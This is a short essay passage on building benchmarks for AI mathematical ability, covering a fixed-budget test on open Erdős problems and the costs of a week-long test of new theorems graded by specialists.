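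Using unsolved problems also leaves a test room to measure improvement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems with a budget of $300 each. Astra solved two and the others none. Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test partly to answer Terence Tao's complaints that companies announce successes without failures, and often don't disclose their costs or how much mathematicians helped. A fixed list and budget address all three complaints. But each problem can be used only until somebody publishes a solution, and the results don't show how many problems the best mathematicians would solve for the same money.

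Epoch AI advises designers of new benchmarks to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks at which human experts are still better. In a test of superhuman mathematical ability, easy grading is worth keeping, and short tasks seem the best convenience to give up. A week-long version of Steinhardt's test could use 50 new theorems each year and give each one to two specialists in its subject. At $100 an hour, the specialists would cost $400,000. The organisers would have to collect the theorems from mathematicians before they post their proofs online, which they usually do months before a journal publishes them.
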